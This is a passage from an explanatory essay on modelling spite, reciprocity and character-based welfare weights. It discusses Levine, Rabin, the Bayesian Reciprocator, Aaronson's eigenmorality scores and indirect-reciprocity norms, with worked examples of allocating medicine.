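A selfish responder would accept all of these. A responder with a fixed dislike of other people might reject some, but fixed dislike doesn't fit the whole table. In Levine's analysis, the middle group of players must be indifferent between accepting and rejecting a $7 demand. With λ at 0, this requires a weight of −3/7 on the other player, since 3 − 7 × 3/7 = 0. But the middle group demanded $6 as proposers, and with that weight they would have done better to demand $7 (expected utility 3.71) than $6 (3.43).

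The puzzle disappears if responders treat a $7 demand as a sign of a spiteful proposer. They can then be much less spiteful in general and still be willing to reject it. Levine's preferred estimates set λ at 0.45 and divide people into three groups. Altruistic people, with an a of 0.29, are 28% of the population, "normal" people, with −0.22, are 52%, and spiteful people, with −0.9, are 20%. The formula then gives these weights:

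| | Toward an altruistic person | Toward a normal person | Toward a spiteful person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruistic** | 0.29 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| **Normal** | −0.06 | −0.22 | −0.43 |
| **Spiteful** | −0.53 | −0.69 | −0.90 |

These numbers imply that a normal person would pay about 22 cents to take a dollar away from a stranger they knew nothing about. Levine was surprised by how many people seemed so spiteful.

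The model did well in one real test. In a "centipede" game, two players take turns choosing whether to take 80% of a pot of money or pass, which doubles the pot. At the last move, a player could take $3.20 and leave the other $0.80, or pass and get $1.60 while the other got $6.40. Eighteen per cent of the players who reached this move passed. Levine used this figure to set the altruists' a at 0.29, then predicted the earlier moves without adjusting anything else. Players lost an average of 1.5 cents per game compared with the best choices under the model, whereas the loss would have been 14.5 cents if everyone were assumed to be selfish.

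Other experiments fit less well. In the dictator game, one player decides whether to give the other some money. A dollar given away costs the giver a dollar, so nobody with a weight below 1 should give anything, but people do. In a four-player game that let people hurt each other, they showed far less spite than the estimates predict. Nobody in that game could respond to a spiteful move, and Levine concluded that people may retaliate because they were treated badly, not only because the treatment reveals what kind of person the other player is.

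### What else could Ben have done?

Rabin had already built a model in which treatment matters directly. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, measures how kind a player is by comparing what they give the other player with what they could have given:

Kindness = (payoff given − equitable payoff) / (highest possible payoff − lowest possible payoff)

A player's equitable payoff is halfway between the highest and lowest payoffs that the other player could give them without waste. An option is wasteful if another would make one player better off and neither worse off.

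Suppose Ben divides 10 units, keeping 6 and giving Ann 4. If his only alternative was to give her 8, the equitable payoff is 6 and his kindness is (4 − 6) / (8 − 4) = −0.5. If his only alternative was to keep all 10, the equitable payoff is 2 and his kindness is (4 − 2) / (4 − 0) = 0.5. Ann gets 4 either way, but she has a reason to resent him in the first case and to thank him in the second.

Real players respond to a proposer's intentions as well as to the payoffs. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which proposers could offer a split of 8 points for themselves and 2 for the responder. Responders rejected this split 44% of the time when the alternative was 5 each, but only 9% of the time when the alternative was 10 for the proposer and nothing for the responder.

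Rabin acknowledges that the formula is crude. With two efficient options, kindness is always 0.5 or −0.5, however small the difference between them. If Ben gave Ann 4 when he could have given her 4.01, he would score −0.5, the same as if he could have given her 8. Rabin proves that the paper's general results also hold for a broad class of other kindness functions.

### Returning kindness

In Rabin's model, a player maximises:

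Utility = own payoff + other's kindness × (1 + own kindness)

The other's kindness is measured by how kind the player believes the other is being. If it is positive, the player gains utility by being kind in return, and if it is negative, by being unkind. Because of the 1 in the brackets, mistreatment leaves a person worse off even after they have taken revenge.

Consider a prisoner's dilemma with small stakes, in which both players get 0.4 if they cooperate and 0.1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0.6 and the other gets 0. Cooperating has a kindness of 0.5 and defecting −0.5. If each player expects the other to cooperate, and to expect cooperation in return, the utilities are:

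Cooperate: 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.15

Defect: 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.85

If they both expect defection instead:

Cooperate: 0 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.75

Defect: 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.15

So mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, because neither player would gain by changing only their own move. The same two people could end up in either, depending on what they expect. This is realistic, but a designer who knew everyone's utility function still couldn't tell whether they would cooperate. Rabin also shows that every game has an equilibrium in which neither player is kind, at least if the kindness function is continuous. Being kind means giving up some of one's own payoff, and no one has a selfish reason to do that for a person who is being mean.

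Raising the stakes removes the equilibrium in which both players cooperate. If we multiply all the payoffs by ten, defecting against a cooperator gives 6.25 and cooperating gives 4.75. The equilibrium also disappears if a law forces your partner to cooperate. You receive the same help as before, but your partner's kindness is 0 because they didn't choose to give it. At the original payoffs, cooperating then gives you 0.4 and defecting gives 0.6, so you defect.

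Rabin counts these feelings about kindness as part of people's welfare, which lets a welfare-only objective take some account of intentions. In one of Rabin's examples, two shoppers reach for the last two cans of soup. If both grab or both share, each gets one can. If a can is worth 0.1, each shopper's utility is 0.85 when they share and −0.15 when they grab, so an objective that added up these utilities would rank sharing higher. But that ranking would depend on what the shoppers believe about each other. If Ben tries and fails to poison Ann's tea and she never suspects it, his intention has no effect on her utility.

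### When one player moves first

Rabin's model treats players as if they chose their whole strategies at once. *A theory of sequential reciprocity* (Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, 2004) shows that this can lead to implausible predictions when one player moves first. Suppose Ann and Cara play a prisoner's dilemma in which Cara sees Ann's move before choosing her own. In Rabin's model, Cara's plan can be to cooperate whatever Ann does. She expects Ann to cooperate, which would be kind, and if Ann does, Cara never has to carry out the rest of the plan. But if Ann defected, it would make little sense for Cara to keep believing that Ann was kind and to reward her for it. In experiments with games of this type, almost nobody cooperated after the first player defected.

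Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger fix this by having players update their beliefs after every move and choose the best response to the new ones. Once Ann has defected, Cara has to regard her as unkind, so reciprocity gives Cara a reason to defect too.

Whether an act is kind also depends on the actor's beliefs. Suppose Ann can end a game at once, which gives Cara a payoff of 1, or let Cara choose between two further outcomes. Letting the game continue is kind if Ann expects Cara to choose an outcome that gives Cara 2, and unkind if she expects Cara to end up with less than 1. Cara can't tell from the move alone whether Ann was kind, so she has to work out what Ann expected her to do.

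Not every alternative should count in judging how kind a choice is. *A Theory of Sequential Reciprocity* (Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, 1998), an earlier version of the theory, considers a player who can give the other 0 or 2, or choose a third option that would hurt both players and leave the other with −1,000. Compared with −1,000, a payoff of 0 looks generous. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger think the third option should not affect how kind the other two are. This is surely right, since a mugger who takes only your wallet is not being kind just because he could have blown up the whole street and killed himself too.

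### Chosen moves and dice

If intentions matter, people should respond differently to the same outcome when nobody chose it. Falk and colleagues tested this in 1998 with 112 students in Zurich. The students played in pairs, each starting with 12 points. Player A could take up to 6 points from player B or give B up to 6, and the experimenters tripled any gift. B could then reward A by handing over points one for one, or punish A by giving up 1 point for every 3 that A lost. Before learning A's move, each B had to say how they would respond to every possible move.

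In 33 pairs, A chose the move. In the other 23, the experimenter selected it by rolling two dice in front of B. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers matched the dice's odds to the choices people had made in an earlier experiment, so that the dice were no more likely than people to select a hostile move. They showed these odds to the Bs in both groups.

| | A chose the move | Dice chose the move |
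|---|---|---|
| Average effect of B's response on A when A took 6 | −8.09 | −1.43 |
| Average effect of B's response on A when A gave 6 | +6.55 | +1.39 |
| Bs who never rewarded or punished | 0% | 30% |
| Bs who rewarded gifts, punished taking, or did both | 76% | 39% |

The remaining Bs followed no clear pattern. An A who deliberately took 6 points ended up about 2 points worse off on average after punishment, but when a dice roll determined that A took 6 points, A kept more than 4 of them. The median B in the dice group didn't reward or punish at all.

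A referee objected that people may become angry about an unlucky roll only when it happens. If so, asking them to respond in advance would understate how much they punish bad luck, and so exaggerate the role of intentions. That is possible, but the gap in punishment is large. Results from the mini-ultimatum game, where a person made every offer, also support the importance of intentions.

Outcomes also mattered, since 39% of the Bs in the dice group still rewarded or punished A for something A had not done. Falk and colleagues therefore reject both models in which only outcomes matter and models in which only intentions matter, such as those of Rabin and of Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger. They think a model combining the two fits best.

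Levine's approach can explain why punishment was weaker in the dice group, since a roll reveals nothing about A's character. It can't explain why some people rewarded A after some rolls and punished A after others, because their opinion of A should have stayed the same. Falk and colleagues don't mention a further problem with Levine's formula. B gave up a point for each point of reward, so no B with a weight below 1 should have rewarded anyone, but 61% of the Bs did so when A chose the move.

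These results describe what people do but don't show that people are right to do it. But most of us accept the distinction in ordinary life, as when we ask whether Ben infected Ann by accident or on purpose.

### The Bayesian Reciprocator

The models so far describe attitudes, but say less about how a player could learn another's attitude from a few ambiguous moves. In 2025, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, proposed an artificial agent that does this, the Bayesian Reciprocator. "Theory of mind" is the ability to infer what others believe and want. The agent's utility is:

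Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σⱼ Rⱼ × Bᵢⱼ

Here Rᵢ is agent i's own payoff, Rⱼ is another player's payoff, and Bᵢⱼ is the probability i assigns to j having the same kind of utility function as i. The agent values j's payoff as much as its own if it is certain that j is another reciprocator, and ignores j's payoff if it is certain that j is not. Unlike Levine's weight, this one can't be negative, so the agent never wants anyone to suffer. The comparison of utility functions covers only how players value others' payoffs, so shared tastes and memories, which would raise someone's weight under Hendrycks's Eigenism, make no difference.

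The agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that a new partner is a reciprocator, and divides the rest equally among the other types it knows about. In the main simulations, these were selfish players, who value only their own payoff, and altruistic players, who value everyone's payoff equally, so each type started at 0.25.

After each move, the agent updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each type by the chance that a player of that type would have made the move, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Players make mistakes at a rate ε, so this chance is 1 − ε if the move is the one that type intends to make, and ε divided by the number of available moves otherwise.

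### Justified and selfish refusals

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate the update with two players, Alice and Bob, who take turns choosing to "give", which lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, or to "keep", which changes neither payoff. If Bob is a reciprocator, giving is worth −1 + 3B to him, where B is the probability he assigns to Alice being a reciprocator. He therefore gives when B is above 1/3, as it is at its starting value of 0.5.

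Suppose Alice moves first and keeps, and ε is 0.1. A selfish player would have kept, so the chance of this move is 0.9 if Alice is selfish. A reciprocator or an altruist would have given, so for them it is 0.1 / 2 = 0.05. The update is:

Reciprocator: 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025

Altruistic: 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125

Selfish: 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225

Dividing each by their sum, 0.2625, gives probabilities of about 0.10, 0.05 and 0.86. Bob now thinks Alice is probably selfish, and he keeps on his next turn.

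But suppose Bob had moved first and had kept by mistake. By the same calculation, a reciprocator in Alice's position would then have thought that Bob was probably selfish, and would have kept too. Her refusal now fits a reciprocator as well as it fits a selfish player, and Bob's probability that she is a reciprocator rises to 0.65. Here are all four cases:

| Bob's earlier move | Alice's move | Reciprocator | Altruistic | Selfish | Bob's next move |
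|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Keep | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.86 | Keep |
| None | Give | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.02 | Give |
| Keep | Keep | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.33 | Give |
| Keep | Give | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.05 | Keep |

The agent can therefore tell a justified refusal from one that looks selfish by considering what the other player believed at the time. Tit-for-tat can't do this because it responds only to the last move. If Alice kept because Bob had kept, tit-for-tat would still make Bob keep again.

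This reasoning could go on forever, since Bob's view of Alice depends on her view of him, which depends on his view of her. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues stop the regress by assuming that both players know they have seen the same moves. Bob can then assume that Alice believes what an outside observer would believe after seeing those moves.

Past cooperation also makes the agent more forgiving. If Bob is already 99% sure that Alice is a reciprocator, with the other 1% split equally, a single unexplained refusal lowers his confidence only to about 91%, and he keeps giving.

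### Results in simulated populations

The researchers tested the agent with a program that generates a new game for every interaction, with different costs, benefits and numbers of options. Ten players interacted in each generation, and types that earned more were more likely to be copied into the next. Selfish players became the most common type when each group of players had one or two interactions per generation, but reciprocators did when there were three or more. With nine interactions, reciprocators beat selfish players as long as fewer than about 30% of moves were mistakes. They also beat a type that tried to keep its payoffs equal to its partners'.

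Another set of simulations placed the reciprocator in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against well-known fixed strategies, including always defecting, tit-for-tat, a more generous tit-for-tat, and "win-stay-lose-shift", which repeats its last move if that went well and otherwise switches. Without the reciprocator, the cooperative strategies broke down once more than about 10% of moves were mistakes, and unconditional defectors took over. With the reciprocator, cooperation survived at two to three times that error rate. It also survived in shorter games, and when the benefit of cooperating was smaller relative to what the cooperator gave up.

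This protects against bad partners better than the utilitarian learners' objective, the sum of payoffs, which left them cooperating with selfish partners who exploited them. But the agent had the advantage of knowing every payoff and starting with a list of possible types that included every type in the simulation. If it met a partner of any other type, it would have to interpret that partner's behaviour as if it came from one of the listed types.

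Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say that nobody can fake the behaviour of a reciprocator without adopting it. That holds for the selfish players in their simulations, who took the highest payoff available in each game. But a selfish player who planned ahead could act like a reciprocator while the stakes were low, then defect when they were high. This would be the obvious strategy for a malicious person who wants to look kind.

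### Whose ranking is it?

Each of these utility functions describes one person's preferences and doesn't tell a planner how to rank outcomes for everybody. The reciprocator never values another player's payoff above its own. A reciprocator doctor who had the same illness as Ann and would benefit equally from the dose would never strictly prefer to give it to her, however kind she was.

Adding up everyone's utilities doesn't produce an impartial ranking either. Suppose λ is 0.5 in Levine's formula and society consists of Ann, whose a is 0.6, and Ben, whose a is −0.9. Ann's weight on Ben is (0.6 − 0.45) / 1.5 = 0.1, and Ben's weight on Ann is (−0.9 + 0.3) / 1.5 = −0.4. As in the example of the hostile crowd, each person's welfare counts for 1 plus the weight that others put on it, so Ann's welfare has a weight of 0.6 in the total and Ben's has a weight of 1.1.

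A dose worth 10 to either Ann or Ben now adds 6 to total utility if Ann gets it and 11 if Ben does, because Ann wishes Ben well and he wishes her ill. Maximising the total therefore means giving the dose to Ben, even though both of them give more weight to kind people than to malicious ones.

A planner could instead use the weights of a single observer, such as the doctor's 0.4 for Ann and −0.1 for Ben. This would favour Ann, but the planner would need a reason to choose that doctor over the kinder one, who would give Ben the spare dose. Levine's estimates can't provide one, because they describe how much people care about each other, not how much they should.

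### Partners who are different but harmless

The last row of the table for Alice and Bob shows another serious flaw in the reciprocator. Bob has refused to help Alice, and she helps him anyway. Bob concludes that she is probably altruistic rather than a reciprocator, so he stops helping her. If she had retaliated, he would have helped her on his next turn.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their agent a "parochial cooperator" because it values the welfare only of players it recognises as its own type. In their simulations, it identified selfish partners within a few moves but took longer to tell altruists from reciprocators, since both begin by cooperating. It therefore helps unconditional altruists at first, but stops once it has identified them.

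A designer could change the formula so that B is the probability that the other player is either a reciprocator or an altruist. Bob would then give Alice a weight of about 0.95 after her generous move. This seems much closer to what most people mean by rewarding good character. It might also make cooperation less stable, because altruists could become common and selfish players could then exploit them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did not report testing this version.

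Even the revised formula would be a poor guide to treating babies and animals. A baby who never gets to make a move provides no evidence about its type, so the agent would keep its initial probability. If the agent knew that babies are neither reciprocators nor altruists, it would give them a weight of 0, the same as a selfish adult who had refused to help a hundred times.

The original formula doesn't always favour Ann either. Suppose she is kind to everyone, including Ben, and a reciprocator doctor has known them both for years. The doctor has learned that neither of them is a reciprocator. Both now have a weight close to 0, so the doctor has almost no reason to prefer giving the dose to Ann.

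## Scoring character from a record of conduct

A hospital that wanted to weight welfare by character would need a score for each patient's character, which it could calculate from a record of who helped whom alone. The agent that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built, by contrast, has to infer its partners' utility functions.

Counting acts of help isn't enough to score character. Suppose Ann refused to drive Ben to a house he meant to burgle, and Cara refused to fetch Ann's medicine when Ann was ill. Each has one refusal on her record. To treat the refusals differently, the hospital has to know already that Ann is good and Ben is bad, which is what the score was supposed to measure.

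In *Eigenmorality* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines moral people circularly, as those who cooperate with other moral people and refuse to cooperate with immoral ones. Google's original ranking method, PageRank, is also circular, since it treats a web page as important if important pages link to it. The mathematics behind PageRank can also turn Aaronson's definition into numerical scores.

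### Solving the circle

Give everyone the same score to start with, then update the scores in rounds:

New score of i = mᵢ₁·s₁ + mᵢ₂·s₂ + … + mᵢₙ·sₙ

Here sⱼ is person j's current score, and mᵢⱼ measures how cooperatively i treats j. Helping someone with a high score therefore counts for more than helping someone with a low one.

After enough rounds, the scores usually settle into fixed proportions, and another round multiplies them all by the same number. A list of scores with this property is an eigenvector of the table of m's, and the multiplier is its eigenvalue. The updating normally leads to the principal eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue. *Note on Computing Ratings from Eigenvectors* (2010) uses the same method to rate players from the results of their games. After publishing the idea, Aaronson learned that a Stanford group had used a similar one in 2003 to find trustworthy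 computers in a file-sharing network.

### Four players

Axelrod is a software library for running prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Axelrod's *Calculate Morality Metrics*, a page of its documentation, gives an example with four players. One always cooperates, one always defects and one plays tit-for-tat. The fourth, the "grudger", cooperates until its opponent defects once, then defects for the rest of the match. The table shows how often each player cooperates with each of the others and with a copy of itself:

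| | With always-cooperate | With always-defect | With tit-for-tat | With grudger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always-cooperate** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Always-defect** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 1 |
| **Grudger** | 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 1 |

The 0.005 comes from cooperating with the defector once, at the start of a match of 200 rounds.

If everyone starts with a score of 1, the first update gives 4, 0, 3.005 and 3.005. The always-cooperate player is ahead because it also helped the defector. But the defector's score is now 0, so helping it adds nothing in the second update, and the other three players all get 4 + 3.005 + 3.005 = 10.01. Every later update multiplies their scores by 3. The scores are 0.58, 0, 0.58 and 0.58 when scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Aaronson and his former student Tyler Singer-Clark call this version "eigenjesus" because a player never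 loses points for turning the other cheek.

Their other version, "eigenmoses", measures cooperation from −1 to 1. A cooperation rate of r becomes 2r − 1, so constant cooperation counts as 1, constant defection as −1, and 0.005 as −0.99. Here are the updates, with the highest score set to 1 each time:

| Update | Always-cooperate | Always-defect | Tit-for-tat | Grudger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
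| 2 | 0.34 | −0.34 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.57 | −0.57 | 1 | 1 |
| Final | 0.62 | −0.62 | 1 | 1 |

Scaled so that the squares add up to 1, the final scores are 0.37, −0.37, 0.60 and 0.60. One more update shows where the difference comes from:

Always-cooperate: 0.37 − 0.37 + 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20

Tit-for-tat: 0.37 + 0.37 + 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.94

Dividing both by the eigenvalue, 3.23, gives 0.37 and 0.60 again. The second term in each line comes from how the player treats the defector. Always-cooperate loses 0.37 for cooperating with it, and tit-for-tat gains 0.37 for refusing to.

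The three ways of scoring the players treat refusal quite differently:

| | Average rate of helping others | Eigenjesus | Eigenmoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 1 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | −0.37 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Grudger | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The plain average marks tit-for-tat down for refusing the defector. Eigenjesus excuses the refusal, and eigenmoses rewards it.

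### A larger tournament

*Morality metrics on iterated prisoner's dilemma players* (Singer-Clark, 2014) applied such scores to a tournament with a wider mix of strategies, without arguing for any one moral view. According to Aaronson, the always-cooperate player scored highest on eigenjesus and the always-defect player lowest, as the mathematics guarantees. Tit-for-tat scored in the middle, below its more generous variants.

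Tit-for-two-tats, a more patient version of tit-for-tat, scored highest on eigenmoses. Tit-for-tat itself came sixth, and always-cooperate fell below the median. Always-defect came last again, although this time that wasn't guaranteed, because a defector earns credit on eigenmoses for defecting against other bad players.

These rankings are close to what many people would expect. But the players could see only how their partners treated them, so they could not refuse to cooperate with someone for mistreating a third party, which is a large part of what Aaronson's definition requires.

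*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) used both scores, among other measures, in a tournament of language models against 240 classic strategies. The models often settled into cooperation with highly cooperative opponents and moved toward defection against those that mostly defected, roughly the pattern eigenmoses rewards.

Molnar, Hammond and Fu (2023), in *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that a player's score depends on who else is playing. If a second always-defect player joins the four above, always-cooperate's eigenmoses score falls from 62% to 46% of tit-for-tat's, although it treats everyone as before. Molnar and colleagues instead average a player's conduct over every possible opponent in a simple class. This gives each strategy a fixed score, but it requires knowing what the player would do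 against opponents it has never met, and a hospital has only Ben's record with the people he did meet.

### Medicine by score

Suppose Ann treats people as the always-cooperate player does, Ben treats them as the always-defect player does, and the hospital uses their scores as welfare weights. Under eigenjesus, a dose worth 10 adds 5.8 to the total if Ann gets it and nothing if Ben does. The hospital would give the dose to Ann, but it would also have no reason to give Ben a spare one. Under eigenmoses, treating Ann adds 3.7 and treating Ben subtracts 3.7, so the hospital would throw the spare dose away rather than give it to Ben. Ben's negative weight violates the Pareto principle, as any negative weight does.

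Eigenmoses also puts Ann behind the grudger, whose treatment would add 6.0, because she was kind to Ben and the grudger wasn't. The table of cooperation rates records nursing Ben through the flu in the same way as driving him to a burglary, so it can't show whether Ann's kindness made it easier for him to hurt others. A defender of the ranking could say that people who help Ben do make it easier. Aaronson raises this possibility with the example of a woman who knowingly marries an unrepentant armed robber, and asks whether her love for him counts for or against her.

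Babies never cooperate with anyone, so they again get the same weight as Ben, which is 0 under eigenjesus. The people who look after them get no credit for it, and under eigenmoses they could even lose points.

A milder scheme would add each person's score to a basic weight of 1. On eigenmoses, Ann's weight would be 1.37 and Ben's 0.63, so Ben would get the dose only if it were worth more than about 22 to him. But an eigenvector fixes only the proportions between scores, so the hospital would still have to decide how much character should matter. If it set the highest score to 1 instead of making the squares of the scores add up to 1, the weights would be 1.62 and 0.38, and the dose would have to be worth more than about 42 to Ben. Making the squares add up to 1 also shrinks the scores as the population grows. In a town of a million equally good people, each would score 0.001, and character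 would make almost no difference to anyone's weight.

### Judging those who refuse

Game theorists have studied similar scores in work on indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. In the usual model, the donation game, a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. An observer then labels the donor good or bad according to a social norm. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) compares four norms, which differ only in how they judge conduct toward bad people:

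| Norm | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Image scoring resembles the plain average because it ignores whom the donor refused. Simple standing excuses refusing a bad person, as eigenjesus did in the four-player example. Stern judging requires refusing a bad person, which makes it closer to eigenmoses. An older norm, called standing, also considers the donor's own reputation. Under this norm, good people stay good unless they refuse a good person, and bad people become good only by helping someone.

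*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known weakness of image scoring. Anyone who refuses to help Ben damages their own reputation, so they have a reason to help him no matter how he behaves.

In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) simulated 64 tribes of 64 people, giving each tribe its own norm. Successful strategies spread within a tribe, and when two tribes came into conflict, the loser's norm moved toward the winner's. The norm that emerged was stern judging. Pacheco and colleagues attribute its success to its simplicity, since there is always one good move and one bad one, and a single good move can repair a bad reputation. In a separate comparison, image scoring did much worse than stern judging and both kinds of standing.

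Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, tested 1,048,576 combinations of a norm for judging people and a strategy for how to act. They covered prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and "snowdrift" games, in which the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. With error rates of 2%, 1,024 combinations were both highly cooperative and highly stable. In all of these, people in good standing help only others in good standing. People also count as good under the norm exactly when they act as the strategy prescribes, at least when the other player follows the strategy too.

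Simple standing is not among them, because it counts helping Ben as good even though the strategy is to refuse him. This lets people who help everyone spread in some stag hunts. As errors become very rare, the only combinations that stay stable in every game also include contrition, meaning that people in bad standing cooperate with everyone to make amends.

Eigenmoses has no such way to make up for past refusals. If Ben refuses Ann for 100 rounds and then helps her for 100, his cooperation rate is 0.5 and his entry for her is 0. He would get the same entry if he helped her first and then refused her.

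These studies give a utilitarian some reason to mark Ann down for helping Ben, because doing so may keep other people cooperating. Bentham justified punishment in a similar way. But a norm can keep people cooperating even if it rests on a mistaken view of what people deserve or how much their pain matters.

### When observers make mistakes

The studies by Pacheco and Peña assume that everyone shares the same opinion of each person, even if that opinion is sometimes wrong. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) gives a full account of which norms are stable under this assumption when people make errors.

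*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) gives a simple condition for one kind of error. If observers assign the wrong label with probability μ, stable norms for helping exist only when

(1 − 2μ) × b > c

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, μ must be below 1/3. Even at μ = 0.1, under the best of these norms, one person in ten has a bad label at any time although everyone is following the rules. A hospital that used the labels to decide who gets medicine first would put those people last.

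The results are much worse when observers form separate opinions. Suppose Cara thinks Ben is good and Dev thinks he is bad, and both watch Ann help him. Under stern judging, Cara now thinks Ann is good and Dev thinks she is bad. If Ann had refused, their opinions of her would have been reversed. Either way, their disagreement about Ben leads them to disagree about Ann, and then about whoever deals with her next. Under simple standing, both would approve of Ann's help, so the disagreement would not spread.

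Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated private reputations under eight norms that earlier research had found to sustain cooperation when reputations are public. Observers misread 5% of the actions they saw. Under stern judging, reputations became random, so people who always defected were rated good half the time. Under simple standing, observers rated 31% of these defectors as good, because a bad person can earn a good label by refusing to help another bad person. When people could also copy more successful strategies, almost the whole population became defectors under both norms.

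Only the "consistent standing" rule competed successfully against defectors and people who help everyone. It works like stern judging, except that two people in bad standing should help each other. Even so, average cooperation rarely rose above 65%.

Finer scores help cooperation withstand observers' mistakes. Schmid and colleagues replaced the two labels with a scale, for example from −5 to 5, on which each good act adds a point and each bad act subtracts one. Anyone at 0 or above counts as good, so someone at 3 still counts as good after three mistaken bad marks. With this change, four of the eight norms kept cooperation well above 75% even when observers misread 10% of actions.

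Eigenjesus and eigenmoses are graded too, and misreading one move in 200 changes a cooperation rate by only 0.005. But a player's own mistakes can have much larger effects. If tit-for-tat accidentally defects once against the grudger, the grudger will defect for the rest of the match, and the scores will not distinguish the resulting feud from a deliberate one. Molnar and colleagues list this failure to account for error as one of the method's drawbacks.

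### A cruel majority

Schmid and colleagues note that disagreements can split a population into groups that regard each other as bad, even though everyone follows the same norm. Aaronson's own counterexample shows how his scores judge a divided society. Suppose 98 people always help one another and always mistreat the other two, whom they recognise by some trivial feature such as a long nose. The two help each other and are hostile to the 98. If everybody starts with a score of 1, the first two eigenmoses updates are:

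| | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 98 | 98 − 2 = 96 | (98 × 96) + (2 × 96) = 9,600 |
| Each of the 2 | 2 − 98 = −96 | −(98 × 96) − (2 × 96) = −9,600 |

Each member of the majority ends with a score of 0.1, and each member of the minority with −0.1. The majority earns credit for its cruelty because its victims have negative scores. On eigenjesus, the majority also scores about 0.1 and the minority scores 0. Aaronson accepts that most people today would find this verdict uncomfortable.

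The size of the majority does not affect the final scores on eigenmoses. With 51 people on one side and 49 on the other, the first update gives 2 and −2, and the scores still end at 0.1 and −0.1. If two people moved from the larger group to the smaller one, everyone else would change from good to bad or from bad to good.

One possible repair is to count each group as a single player. Each group then gets 1 for how it treats itself and −1 for how it treats the other, for a total of 0, so neither is scored as wicked. But a criminal gang at war with its neighbours would also get 0. Someone would also have to decide who belongs to which group, and people would be scored on what others in their group had done. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* describes reputations assigned to groups rather than individuals as stereotypes.

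### Who started it

The computer scientist Luca Trevisan pointed out that Aaronson's scores can't distinguish a crime syndicate that people hate for its crimes from an equally large ethnic minority that people hate for being different. In both cases, the majority and the minority refuse to cooperate with each other, so the table of cooperation rates is the same.

In reply, Aaronson suggested a new definition, under which a moral agent starts a conflict only with those it has good reason to believe are immoral. The 98 would then lose credit for attacking people because of their noses, while the two would lose none for defending themselves. Credit also depends on what people knew, so someone who shuns Ben only because of his looks gets none if Ben later turns out to be malicious.

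This is a clear improvement, but Aaronson leaves some details open, such as when a victim should forgive an attacker who has reformed. It also needs much better records. The computer running a tournament has a record of who defected first, but two families in a long feud may sincerely disagree about when it started, and the hospital would have to choose between their histories before it could calculate anything.

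### Faked records and record-keepers

Ben can raise his score without becoming kinder. Suppose ten honest people always help one another and always refuse him. If he registers twenty false identities that help him and each other but refuse the ten, his side outnumbers theirs 21 to 10. By the same arithmetic as before, Ben's eigenmoses score becomes positive and the honest people's scores become negative. A commenter on Aaronson's post described a similar attack on search engines, in which robots create vast numbers of empty websites that link to each other.

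He could also exploit the fact that cooperation rates don't reflect how much is at stake. If he does Ann 99 small favours and then poisons her, his rate with her is 0.99. Aaronson raises this problem himself, asking whether a career of lifesaving surgery could outweigh the murder of a child. A designer could give serious acts more weight, but would have to get the weights from outside the record.

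Using the scores to hand out medicine would make both problems worse. In discussing a voting system based on the same mathematics, Aaronson explains that Google's rankings work because people have reasons to link to a page besides raising its rank. Similarly, a record of who helped whom is most informative when nobody expects a reward for being in it. Once medicine depends on the scores, Ben has a reason to do favours for people with high scores, since those favours raise his own score the most, and to ignore people with low ones.

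Whoever keeps the record also has a lot of power. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* points out that the original research on the eight norms assumed a central authority that watches everyone and assigns their reputations. In the society divided 51 to 49, an official would reverse everyone else's scores by leaving three members of the larger group out of the record. Another commenter warned Aaronson that only insiders could manipulate such a system or would notice if it were manipulated. Publishing the formula would help, but outsiders would also need the records to check the results, and publishing everyone's refusals and betrayals would also do harm.

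### Choosing the score

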